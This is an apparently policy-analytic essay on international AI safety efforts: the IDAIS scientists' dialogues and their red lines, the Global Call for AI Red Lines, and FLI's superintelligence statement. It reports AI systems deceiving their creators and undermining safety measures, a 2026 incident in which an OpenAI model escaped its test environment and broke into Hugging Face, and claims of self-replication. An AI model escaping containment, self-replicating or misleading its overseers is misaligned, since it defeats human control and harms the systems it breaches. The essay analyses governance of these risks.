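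FAR.AI, a research non-profit, organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on the meeting, then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that now runs the series. The forum separated from FAR.AI in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Later meetings had local partners, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and, in Shanghai, the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

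According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 24 people signed the Beijing text, about half of them from Chinese institutions. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio is a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The industry signatories were mostly from China and included the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements. No signatory up to 2025 listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

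The participants write quickly. In Beijing they discussed research agendas and possible regulation on the first day and had a statement by the end of it. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but this is the organisers' own account. In London in April 2026 the participants drafted and signed a much longer text within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Participants who dislike a text can presumably decline to sign it without stopping the others, whereas a single delegation can block everyone else in negotiations in Geneva.

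### The five red lines

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), participants at the Beijing meeting proposed five prohibitions and said they would add to the list at later meetings.

Under the heading of autonomous replication or improvement, they wrote that an AI system should be able to copy or improve itself only with explicit human approval and help. The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A company whose engineers approve and take part in the work would not cross the line, however much of the research its AI system did. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper on safeguards for AI systems that do AI research, repeats the demand but replaces "able to" with "allowed to". This wording would let a company build a system capable of improving itself and supervise it, whereas the original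 wording requires the company to limit the system's abilities.

On power seeking, the signatories wrote that no AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence. They did not define "unduly", so a regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether an agent that rents extra computers to finish its task has broken this rule.

They wrote that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This is the only one of the five prohibitions that refers to existing treaties.

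No system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that would cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other red lines. The rule on deception protects the rest, because testers cannot check a model against the others if it hides what it can do.

The signatories wanted to require developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that a model will not cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. International auditors would judge each country's regulations, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets. The signatories also wanted AI developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI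 research budgets on safety.

### Verification, emergencies and a legal compact

The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which is mostly a plan for institutions.

The signatories proposed that each state set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. The authorities would register models, report incidents, agree on tripwires (warning signs that oblige them to act) and prepare a global contingency plan. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every country had a minimum set of these measures.

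Developers would have to produce a safety case before deploying any model above a set capability threshold. A safety case is an analysis of why a design is safe, common in other safety-critical branches of engineering, and the signatories wanted it to be strong enough to convince the scientific community. Governments could also require independent experts to approve it before training continued. But the signatories admitted that tests give only a coarse understanding of a model, and that scientists did not yet know how to control very advanced systems. If so, no developer could have produced a convincing safety case for such a system, and the requirement would have amounted to a ban until the science improved.

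Their third proposal was international funds for verification research. A government has little reason to accept limits on its own developers if it cannot tell whether a rival's developers follow them. The signatories wanted states to be able to check one another's claims without seeing secrets, through methods such as independent audits, software that records what a company has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They argued that trusted verification had made specific agreements possible before, despite geopolitical tension.

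By July 2025, when the group met in Shanghai, its focus was deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. Earlier statements had put such risks largely in the future, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. The scientists called for red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and for more research on systems that are safe by design.

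The April 2026 meeting in London dealt mainly with people who misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains its joint statement. The signatories predicted that within a year criminals and terrorists with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay. They said these thresholds should be part of a "legal compact" because voluntary commitments were not enough. They also asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

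The scientists did not say whether the legal compact would be a treaty between states or an arrangement between each state and its companies. Still, no earlier text had gone further towards binding rules for individual model releases.

The London text is also hard to reconcile with the Beijing list. In 2024 the signatories wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously. Two years later the four founders of the dialogues signed the London text, which stated that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They did not say that developers had crossed the Beijing line, but they no longer asked developers to keep the ability out of their models. Instead they asked for identity checks on users and early access for defenders, which makes sense only if models will keep the ability.

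### Why scientists can agree

The choice of subject is part of the explanation. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) contrasts Western governments' idea of AI safety, which starts from individual rights and democratic values, with China's, which defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. The Beijing signatories avoided that disagreement. Their list omits mass surveillance, social scoring and autonomous weapons. It also omits nuclear command, the one AI danger on which Washington and Beijing later issued a joint commitment.

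Chatham House is probably right that scientists are used to stating uncertainty and having others criticize their work, while politicians are under pressure to sound certain.

Scientists from rival countries may find it easier to agree than their governments do because a scientist who signs a statement gives up very little, whereas a government that accepted the same text would have to register training runs and admit auditors. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that, before one intergovernmental meeting in the summer of 2026, organisers asked governments, companies and others for their priorities. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety.

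The dialogues exist to reduce extreme risks from AI, so researchers who think those risks far-fetched have little reason to attend. The joint statements therefore show that prominent scientists on both sides worry about these risks, but not that the profession as a whole does.

The Venice signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The two are hard to separate because a test of how well a model attacks networks also reveals to a rival how capable the model is. The Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting wants scientists from several countries to develop checks that do not expose trade secrets. But in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* she calls it naive to expect verification to remove politics from decisions such as where to draw a red line.

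### Access and independence

The Chinese participants are generally closer to their state than the Western ones. Two of the Shanghai signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps set standards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes leading Chinese experts as policy entrepreneurs who spent years positioning themselves within China's AI governance system, partly through international meetings. One result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that the association had leading experts but faced obstacles to gaining influence.

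This closeness gives foreign scientists access to officials they could not meet on their own. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and a group that included Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

The Chinese signatures are hard to interpret because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a professor is persuading officials or repeating what they already accept. If the professor is repeating it, the signature still gives foreign negotiators a hint of what Beijing might agree to, but the scientists have changed nothing. Evangelista's test, whether scientists told leaders something unwelcome and still prevailed, is the right one here. The London text may have told Chinese leaders something unwelcome, since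 its signatories thought delays especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, and several leading Chinese companies release their models that way.

Western signatories have ties of their own. Bowman works for Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advised Elon Musk's company xAI.

Chinese officials now talk about loss of control. Xi Jinping first mentioned the risk in a public speech in July 2026, as far as is known, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, which cautions that the party may mean something broader, the preservation of human judgment and power in general. In September 2026 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards referred to recursive self-improvement and to models that deceive or disobey, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on AI risk. But according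 to the same collection, China's UN ambassador warned of a "runaway wild horse" in 2023, before the Beijing meeting, so the dialogues did not introduce the worry, though they may have made officials' language more precise.

### The letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 a much larger group, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, published an open letter. Hinton and Bengio were among the signatories. The letter followed an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. David Lie, a signatory at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*) that the drafters had first consulted people in both AI and computer security.

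The signatories asked for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. It would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. They wanted developers at first to air-gap frontier models, or cut them off from outside networks, and to accept independent oversight. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories considered voluntary commitments insufficient. Six large companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House weeks earlier.

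The Beijing signatories had listed things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The 2026 letter calls for an institution and operating standards, and it assumes that dangerous models exist. Its demands are easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether a laboratory has connected a model to the internet, while there is no agreed test for power seeking. The letter is also less ambitious, because a developer could satisfy it and still build a system that the Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit. The Venice signatories had already proposed an international body with incident reporting two years earlier.

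Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The signatories concede much of this. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger isolation could have prevented.

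The two sides disagree less about the causes than about the remedy. If ordinary carelessness let the models out, companies could fix it with ordinary security work, and there would be no need for a new world body. But governments regulate aviation and nuclear power largely because of engineering failures, and an incident registry would be useful whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. LeCun's objection is stronger against the claim that the breaches prove loss of control is near.

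Four days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act gives European regulators power over companies that offer models in Europe. Its reach is less clear when an American company is still testing a model in the United States, as OpenAI was when its model escaped.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been more receptive. He recently floated a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release and include a system for reporting incidents. The proposal goes further than the scientists asked, and Canada would have to persuade American companies to report to it.

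## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Twenty-four people signed the Beijing list of red lines in 2024. The organisers of the Global Call wanted hundreds of signatories, including former presidents and Nobel laureates from outside computing, so they asked governments to agree on red lines without saying which ones. Most criticism of the call concerns that choice.

### How the call came about

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), started the project around the time of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Some of his colleagues thought they could finish it in ten days. He expected it to take longer, and later wrote that he had still underestimated it by an order of magnitude.

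According to the acknowledgements of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, he compared possible demands, wrote the first versions in February and coordinated the project until July. CeSIA then formed a partnership with The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI. Tereza Zoumpalova and Caroline Jeanmaire surveyed support for various policy measures and found that red lines had the most. The organisers cite this as proof that red lines are the most widely supported measure, but the support they refer to is among research institutes, think tanks and independent organisations, much like their own.

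The many readers of early drafts included staff of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the campaign group ControlAI and the non-profit SaferAI, as well as Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Adam Khoja, who had led the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, and Fynn Heide, whose Safe AI Forum runs the scientists' dialogues, advised on strategy. The campaigns therefore share people as well as aims, much as Keck and Sikkink would expect of an advocacy network.

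The organisers then recruited signatories through personal contacts, so the published list partly reflects whom they knew. Delfina Belli approached prominent Italians, and the list includes a former Italian prime minister, a former minister, the vice-president of the Chamber of Deputies and the physicist Giorgio Parisi. Fabien Roger of Anthropic and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind were among the signatories who brought in others.

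Arthur Grimonpont, who wrote the first draft of the campaign's FAQ, persuaded Maria Ressa to announce the call. Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, spoke on 22 September 2025 at the General Assembly's commemoration of the UN's 80th anniversary, according to UN News' *UN marks 80th anniversary of its founding* (2025). She mentioned the call while urging an end to the impunity of large technology companies. The delegates did not have to respond, so the call had no official standing.

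Two days later Bengio briefed the Security Council at an open debate on AI, as Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* recounts. In the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he described the call in one sentence, saying that some 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, supported red lines. He did not mention the deadline. He spent more time on concentration of power, malicious use, and the technology that countries would need to check one another's compliance. He also went further than the call's text by warning that AI might one day escape everyone's control, "putting humanity as a whole at risk".

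Segerie reported afterwards that almost all Council members favoured some red lines. The remarks he quoted from Secretary-General Guterres, China and France were mainly about autonomous weapons. Guterres had already called for a treaty on these weapons in 2023, so the debate is weak evidence that the Global Call had influenced anyone.

The organisers also presented the text on 25 September at an AI Safety Connect event at UN headquarters. Two co-founders of The Future Society had started the series. Segerie counted about 300 media mentions.

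### The demand

The text has fewer than 200 words. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and worsen dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. They say some systems have already behaved deceptively, yet people are giving them more autonomy. They want governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

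The signatories also ask that the lines build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that every developer of advanced AI is held to the same thresholds. When they published the text on the online forum LessWrong, the call's organisers argued that nothing in the Seoul pledges stopped companies such as Meta or xAI from setting their thresholds too high or not setting them at all. Careful companies would then lose ground to careless ones. On this reasoning, governments would be making mandatory and uniform what developers have already accepted in principle.

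### Four decisions about the wording

Although AI company leaders had signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, Segerie and his colleagues hesitated for a long time over the word "extinction" and then left it out of the Call. When a LessWrong reader was disappointed, Segerie replied that the word "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing", and that the aim was to build the broadest and most influential coalition possible.

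He based this on advice and on early trials with signatories. Outsiders cannot check these, but his claim is plausible. Hinton, Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song signed both texts, so including the word would probably have put off politicians and general NGOs, but few of the leading AI scientists. Extinction still came up in the material around the call. In the press release, Stuart Russell urged world powers to ensure that advanced AI would not be the last event in human history. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, refers openly to "a substantial risk of extinction".

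The signatories warn instead that it will become harder to exert "meaningful human control". Segerie argued that losing control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and that policymakers and the public find it a more concrete idea. Diplomats also already knew the phrase from the talks on autonomous weapons, where it refers to a person's control over the use of force. The signatories mean people's control over AI in general, and a government can want human control over weapons without having any view on this broader kind.

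One LessWrong reader described how people could lose control without anyone dying, which is a reason to think the new wording was more accurate as well as more diplomatic. In this scenario, AI systems take over most frontier research while human figureheads keep their posts and prosperity keeps everyone content.

The organisers also refused to endorse any particular red line. Segerie wrote that naming one in the text would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". The core team was unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The campaign instead offers examples in its FAQ. A LessWrong reader who already knew of the project thought this approach was an advantage because negotiators would see that the choice was theirs.

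This allowed people who wanted to ban killer robots and people who feared self-improving AI to sign the same text, so a signature is not evidence of support for any given ban. Goodfellow's signature, for example, does not show whether he would accept limits on automated research at his own company. Some signatories had to compromise even on this broad text. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he had signed although he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and saw the behaviour of current models differently.

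The last decision was the deadline, which the organisers justified by arguing that governments would have less room to act if they waited. They cited safety evaluations published by Google DeepMind in 2024, in which experts forecast that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet by themselves as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027.

The campaign's plan for meeting the deadline was more modest than the call itself. The organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or ministers from willing states would launch treaty talks. Neither step would produce enforceable rules by that date. The explainer on the OECD site refers to an "international political agreement", which fits the plan better than the call's demand for enforcement. Because the plan falls short of the call, a government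 could claim to have met the deadline by voting for a resolution.

### Who signed

More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call at its launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. CeSIA, The Future Society and Russell's centre at Berkeley organised the call, with 20 partner organisations.

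By mid-2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed. Most of the famous signatories had joined by the first day, and the number of former heads of state and ministers had risen only from nine to eleven.

By then the organizers claimed 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, which is a generous count. Nine people on the published list won a Nobel Prize in their own right, among them the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu and the chemist Jennifer Doudna. Bengio, Andrew Yao and Joseph Sifakis won only the Turing Award. The count reaches 15 if it includes two scientists from the UN's climate panel, which shared the Peace Prize in 2007, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who accepted the Peace Prize for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Still, Üzümcü may matter more to diplomats than several of the others, because he ran an international body that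 inspects weapons.

Several signatories were sitting politicians, including Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation as a state senator. Legislators like these can influence domestic law but cannot commit a government to an international agreement. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

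The organisations that signed vary more than the individuals, who give the call most of its authority. They include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the British think tank Demos, the protest group PauseAI and a network of Bangladeshi radio NGOs. The TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products, also signed, and its members would presumably gain work from compulsory audits of AI models. The campaign reviews every submission and asks for "significant standing or achievement", but it accepted a digital marketing agency.

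### The example red lines

The organisers say their examples of red lines could command broad international consensus, though the campaign does not endorse them. The table compares the list the organisers published at the launch with the list in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* FAQ by mid-2026.

| What the line would prohibit | Type | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI systems nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions | Use | Launch |
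| Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Use | Launch |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | Launch |
| Systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human | Use | Launch |
| Generating child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | Use | Added later |
| Persuasion beyond expert human level, used to manipulate large populations | Use | Added later |
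| Uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Launch, lengthened later |
| Deploying systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Launch |
| Systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Behaviour | Launch |
| Systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control | Behaviour | Launch |

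The organisers link several of these red lines to precedents that are not treaties. They link nuclear command to the understanding between the United States and China, surveillance to the UNESCO recommendation, and self-replication to the Beijing scientists' statement. The shutdown rule comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 document that hundreds of experts supported.

The cyber line grew the most. The organisers now want it to cover, at a minimum, novices using AI to steal passwords on a mass scale, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a model meets the last condition depends partly on how quickly defenders work, so the same model could be over the line one year and under it the next. In addition to the prohibition in the new line on children, the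 organisers want developers to assess how products for children would affect their rights before releasing them, and to monitor the products afterwards.

Only two of the ten examples, those on self-replication and shutdown, would restrict developing a system. The others apply when somebody releases, deploys or uses one. A company could build a model that helped with biological weapons and keep it on its own computers without crossing the red line on weapons of mass destruction. This is a large gap because companies' internal models are the hardest to oversee from abroad.

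News coverage narrowed the list further. *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, a story in The Star from the news agency AFP, gives nuclear command, autonomous weapons, surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks and impersonation as examples. It omits self-replication and shutdown, the lines that would do most to prevent loss of control.

The explainer on the OECD site uses surveillance to show how the same concern can produce either type of rule. A use red line would forbid a police force to monitor public spaces with an AI system that could do so. A behaviour red line would require the system itself to refuse, so that an AI agent would not track a neighbour's movements even if its owner told it to. The developer would have to prove in advance that the system would refuse, however cleverly anyone phrased the instruction. The explainer compares this to nuclear power,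 where an operator must show that a plant is safe even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. According to the explainer, developers of current language models probably could not supply such proof. Many behaviour red lines would therefore amount to a ban on models already on sale, just as the safety cases that the Venice signatories proposed would also amount to a ban.

### Workshops and the six domains

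After the launch, the organisers moved on to choosing specific red lines. They report holding six workshops within six months, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. They say the participants included researchers from frontier AI companies and officials from the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO. They list no officials from the US or Chinese governments.

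The organisers also say that six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, children's safety, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They see this as a sign of possible convergence on what counts as unacceptable.

That claim can be compared with the London workshop, a closed session on 4 December 2025 at which 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what AI should never be allowed to do. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups their concerns under seven headings. Manipulation and children's safety share a heading, and two others, one on control of critical infrastructure and one on human rights and justice, are missing from the six. The experts discussed rules that would bar AI systems from running power grids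 or water supplies without human intervention, deciding criminal sentences, and profiling people for their political beliefs.

"Independently" also seems too strong, because the same organisers planned the workshops around the call, whose examples already covered most of the six domains. The London session was "directly informed" by the launch, and the one in Delhi on 18 February 2026 also built on the call, according to AI Safety Connect. The IPU, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, cites independent expert assessments for a shorter list of four: cyber capabilities, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Agreement on those four looks fairly solid across the different lists.

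Human rights and mass surveillance are not among the six domains, although the campaign has used mass surveillance as an example since its launch. Human rights may have been left out for diplomatic reasons. The London participants noted that non-democratic states and weak enforcement limit the reach of such red lines.

The workshops seem to have influenced the FAQ. The London participants discussed assessments of children's rights, monitoring after release and limits on "superhuman persuasion", and versions of all three appear in the two lines the organisers added later.

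The participants favoured less ambitious means than the call's signatories did. They broadly agreed that working through existing coalitions and laws would be more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. Governments could, for example, write red lines into their purchasing rules or adapt model laws to local conditions. Several participants preferred to have courts extend existing conventions on CBRN weapons to AI, because new treaties might be weaker. There was strong support for compulsory tests by independent bodies before a model's release. Under one proposal, governments would license private certifiers to carry out the audits, and a company that failed could lose its operating licence. According to the report, its specific lines and recommendations had notable support but not full consensus.

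The Delhi workshop took place alongside the summit where the organisers had hoped governments would endorse the first red lines. CeSIA, which co-organised the workshop, titled that month's newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

### Self-improvement "without explicit human authorization"

The example about self-improving systems covers the danger that most worries many of the scientists. The OECD-site explainer describes autonomous self-replication, meaning that a system copies or improves itself without human approval, as easier to define than power seeking because it involves identifiable actions. That is reasonable for copying, since an investigator can check whether a model's files have appeared on a machine where nobody put them. But researchers had already published a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the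 self-replicating red line*. Segerie replied that it demonstrated replication in principle, but that current systems still could not manage it at full scale on the internet. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a system has crossed the line even for copying, which is easier to check than self-improvement.

Improvement is much harder to define. One LessWrong reader pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware, evaluate models and give feedback during training. The London participants also noted that AI systems already help train and improve other AI systems, which would make any limit politically and technically contentious. If the line covered all this work, every large developer would have crossed it long ago. If it covered only research without any human involvement, a company could comply by keeping one employee to approve what its systems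 proposed. The LessWrong reader doubted that this employee would slow an intelligence explosion much, especially at an aggressive company.

The word "authorization" doesn't specify what must be approved. Managers might approve each experiment, each new model or a whole research programme, and any of these would count as explicit. The Beijing statement also required human help, but the Global Call requires only approval. The word "capable" is ambiguous, as "able to" was in the Beijing statement. Taken literally, the rule bans even a system that always waits for permission. A looser reading bans only disobedience, which is difficult to test for in advance.

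The London participants discussed a narrower rule, an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Inspectors could probably check whether a running model's weights had changed. But the rule would not cover an AI system that designed and trained a separate successor, a scenario closer to how companies now use AI in research.

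Segerie's candidate for a more precise line comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Self-improvement reaches the framework's "critical" threshold if a research agent has superhuman ability, or if for several months OpenAI makes a whole generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The company promises to halt further development once either condition is met, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

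The second test measures results, so it avoids the question of authorisation. But by the time an auditor could confirm several months of progress at that speed, the company would have built several generations of models. Auditors would also need the company's internal records to apply the test. OpenAI promises to stop until safeguards exist, which is weaker than a prohibition in all circumstances.

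Segerie argues that thresholds do not have to be natural to be useful. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power settle on a figure such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and he wrote that he would not mind if someone added or removed a zero, as long as there was a threshold. The argument works well for risks that engineers can estimate. AI research has no equivalent figure yet, so negotiators would have to agree on what to measure before they could agree on a number.

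### Objections and replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the central question was what the red lines were. Another criticism on the forum was that the call hardly differed from a generic demand for regulation and would cause confusion and conflict later, when people had to decide what they had supported. Segerie answered that the call was more specific, because its signatories want an international agreement with hard prohibitions and a deadline, and the organisers give examples in the FAQ. A treaty could state the principle and leave the exact tests to a technical body, which would update them as the science changed. He conceded that the eventual negotiations might be painful.

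He also said that 300 media reports of Nobel laureates calling for global regulation were "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". That is a fair standard for putting a subject on the agenda, but the signatories asked for operational red lines with enforcement. The London participants, many of whom shared the campaign's aims, warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means to verify them. They also expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

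The choice of precedents also drew criticism. The launch FAQ listed the Biological Weapons Convention among treaties showing that hostile powers could cooperate. A LessWrong reader replied that it was a poor model because it lacked adequate verification and the Soviet Union had violated it. Segerie acknowledged the problem and said this was why the call refers to verifiable lines and enforcement. He thought that an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to AI companies, would help tremendously. The organisers later added the Chemical Weapons Convention to the FAQ, noting that its inspectors had overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. That is a better precedent for verification, though inspectors can weigh chemical stockpiles and cannot measure AI systems in the same way.

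They also kept the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which is not binding, in a passage about binding rules.

Others fear that red lines would stop innovation. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society raised this concern with the physicist Anthony Aguirre at the UN event in September 2025, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. Aguirre replied that unregulated development was not the same as progress, and that governments had cooperated before to prevent the worst uses of nuclear technology. His answer is more convincing for red lines on particular uses, such as impersonation, than for the limit on self-improvement, which would deliberately slow some research.

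Some readers who wanted stricter rules asked why the organisers' examples did not mention superintelligence. One argued that bans on particular weapons or on replication might not restrain a system that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals, and that avoiding the subject could encourage politicians to regard it as unserious. Segerie replied that the red line on self-improvement was meant to stop the precursors of such a system.

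That covers only one route to superintelligence. A company whose human researchers got there with more computing power and better methods would not have crossed the line, as long as people could still switch the system off. The signatories name AI that far surpasses human capabilities as the source of the danger, but neither the text nor the examples would forbid building it. Segerie was willing to discuss "more aggressive" lines. One would ban deploying any system that an international panel of experts thought had a non-trivial chance of killing everyone. Another, taken from a letter issued from the Vatican, would forbid developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

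## The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month after the Global Call, whose organisers had not asked for a ban on building AI that far surpasses people. The statement is one 30-word sentence under a short preamble. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They set two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public. FLI's press release is now dated March 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025.

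### What the sentence requires

Governments could not lift the ban until both conditions held, but they would be free to keep it afterwards, so people who never want superintelligence can sign alongside people who hope to build it one day. The first condition is strict because scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which means judging companies' conduct as well as their methods.

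The sentence does not specify who should impose the ban, which could be national parliaments, the UN, or the United States and China together. It also sets no deadline and does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or whether the public has consented. Since AI researchers are divided, whether the ban could be lifted would depend heavily on how many of them could dissent before the consensus was no longer "broad".

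Recognising superintelligence is even harder, because a ban on developing it has to take effect before it exists. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead, and a regulator who followed that version would have to step in much earlier. One reader of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a blog post defending the text, thought neither version could work. He argued that once a machine matches people in every area, more hardware is enough to make it superhuman, so the ban should start with human-level AI. Another reader also wanted that ban but doubted that enough people would sign a statement calling for it.

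According to its preamble, the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. FLI did not intend it as a draft law. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that others know it. Officials who worry about AI but think they are alone will probably keep quiet, and a public list of names might lead them to speak up.

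FLI's president, Max Tegmark, also wanted to stigmatize the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in", according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. Landmine campaigners also relied on stigma, but they were targeting an object that people had seen, while Tegmark was targeting something that companies only planned to build.

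### Who signed, and what they were afraid of

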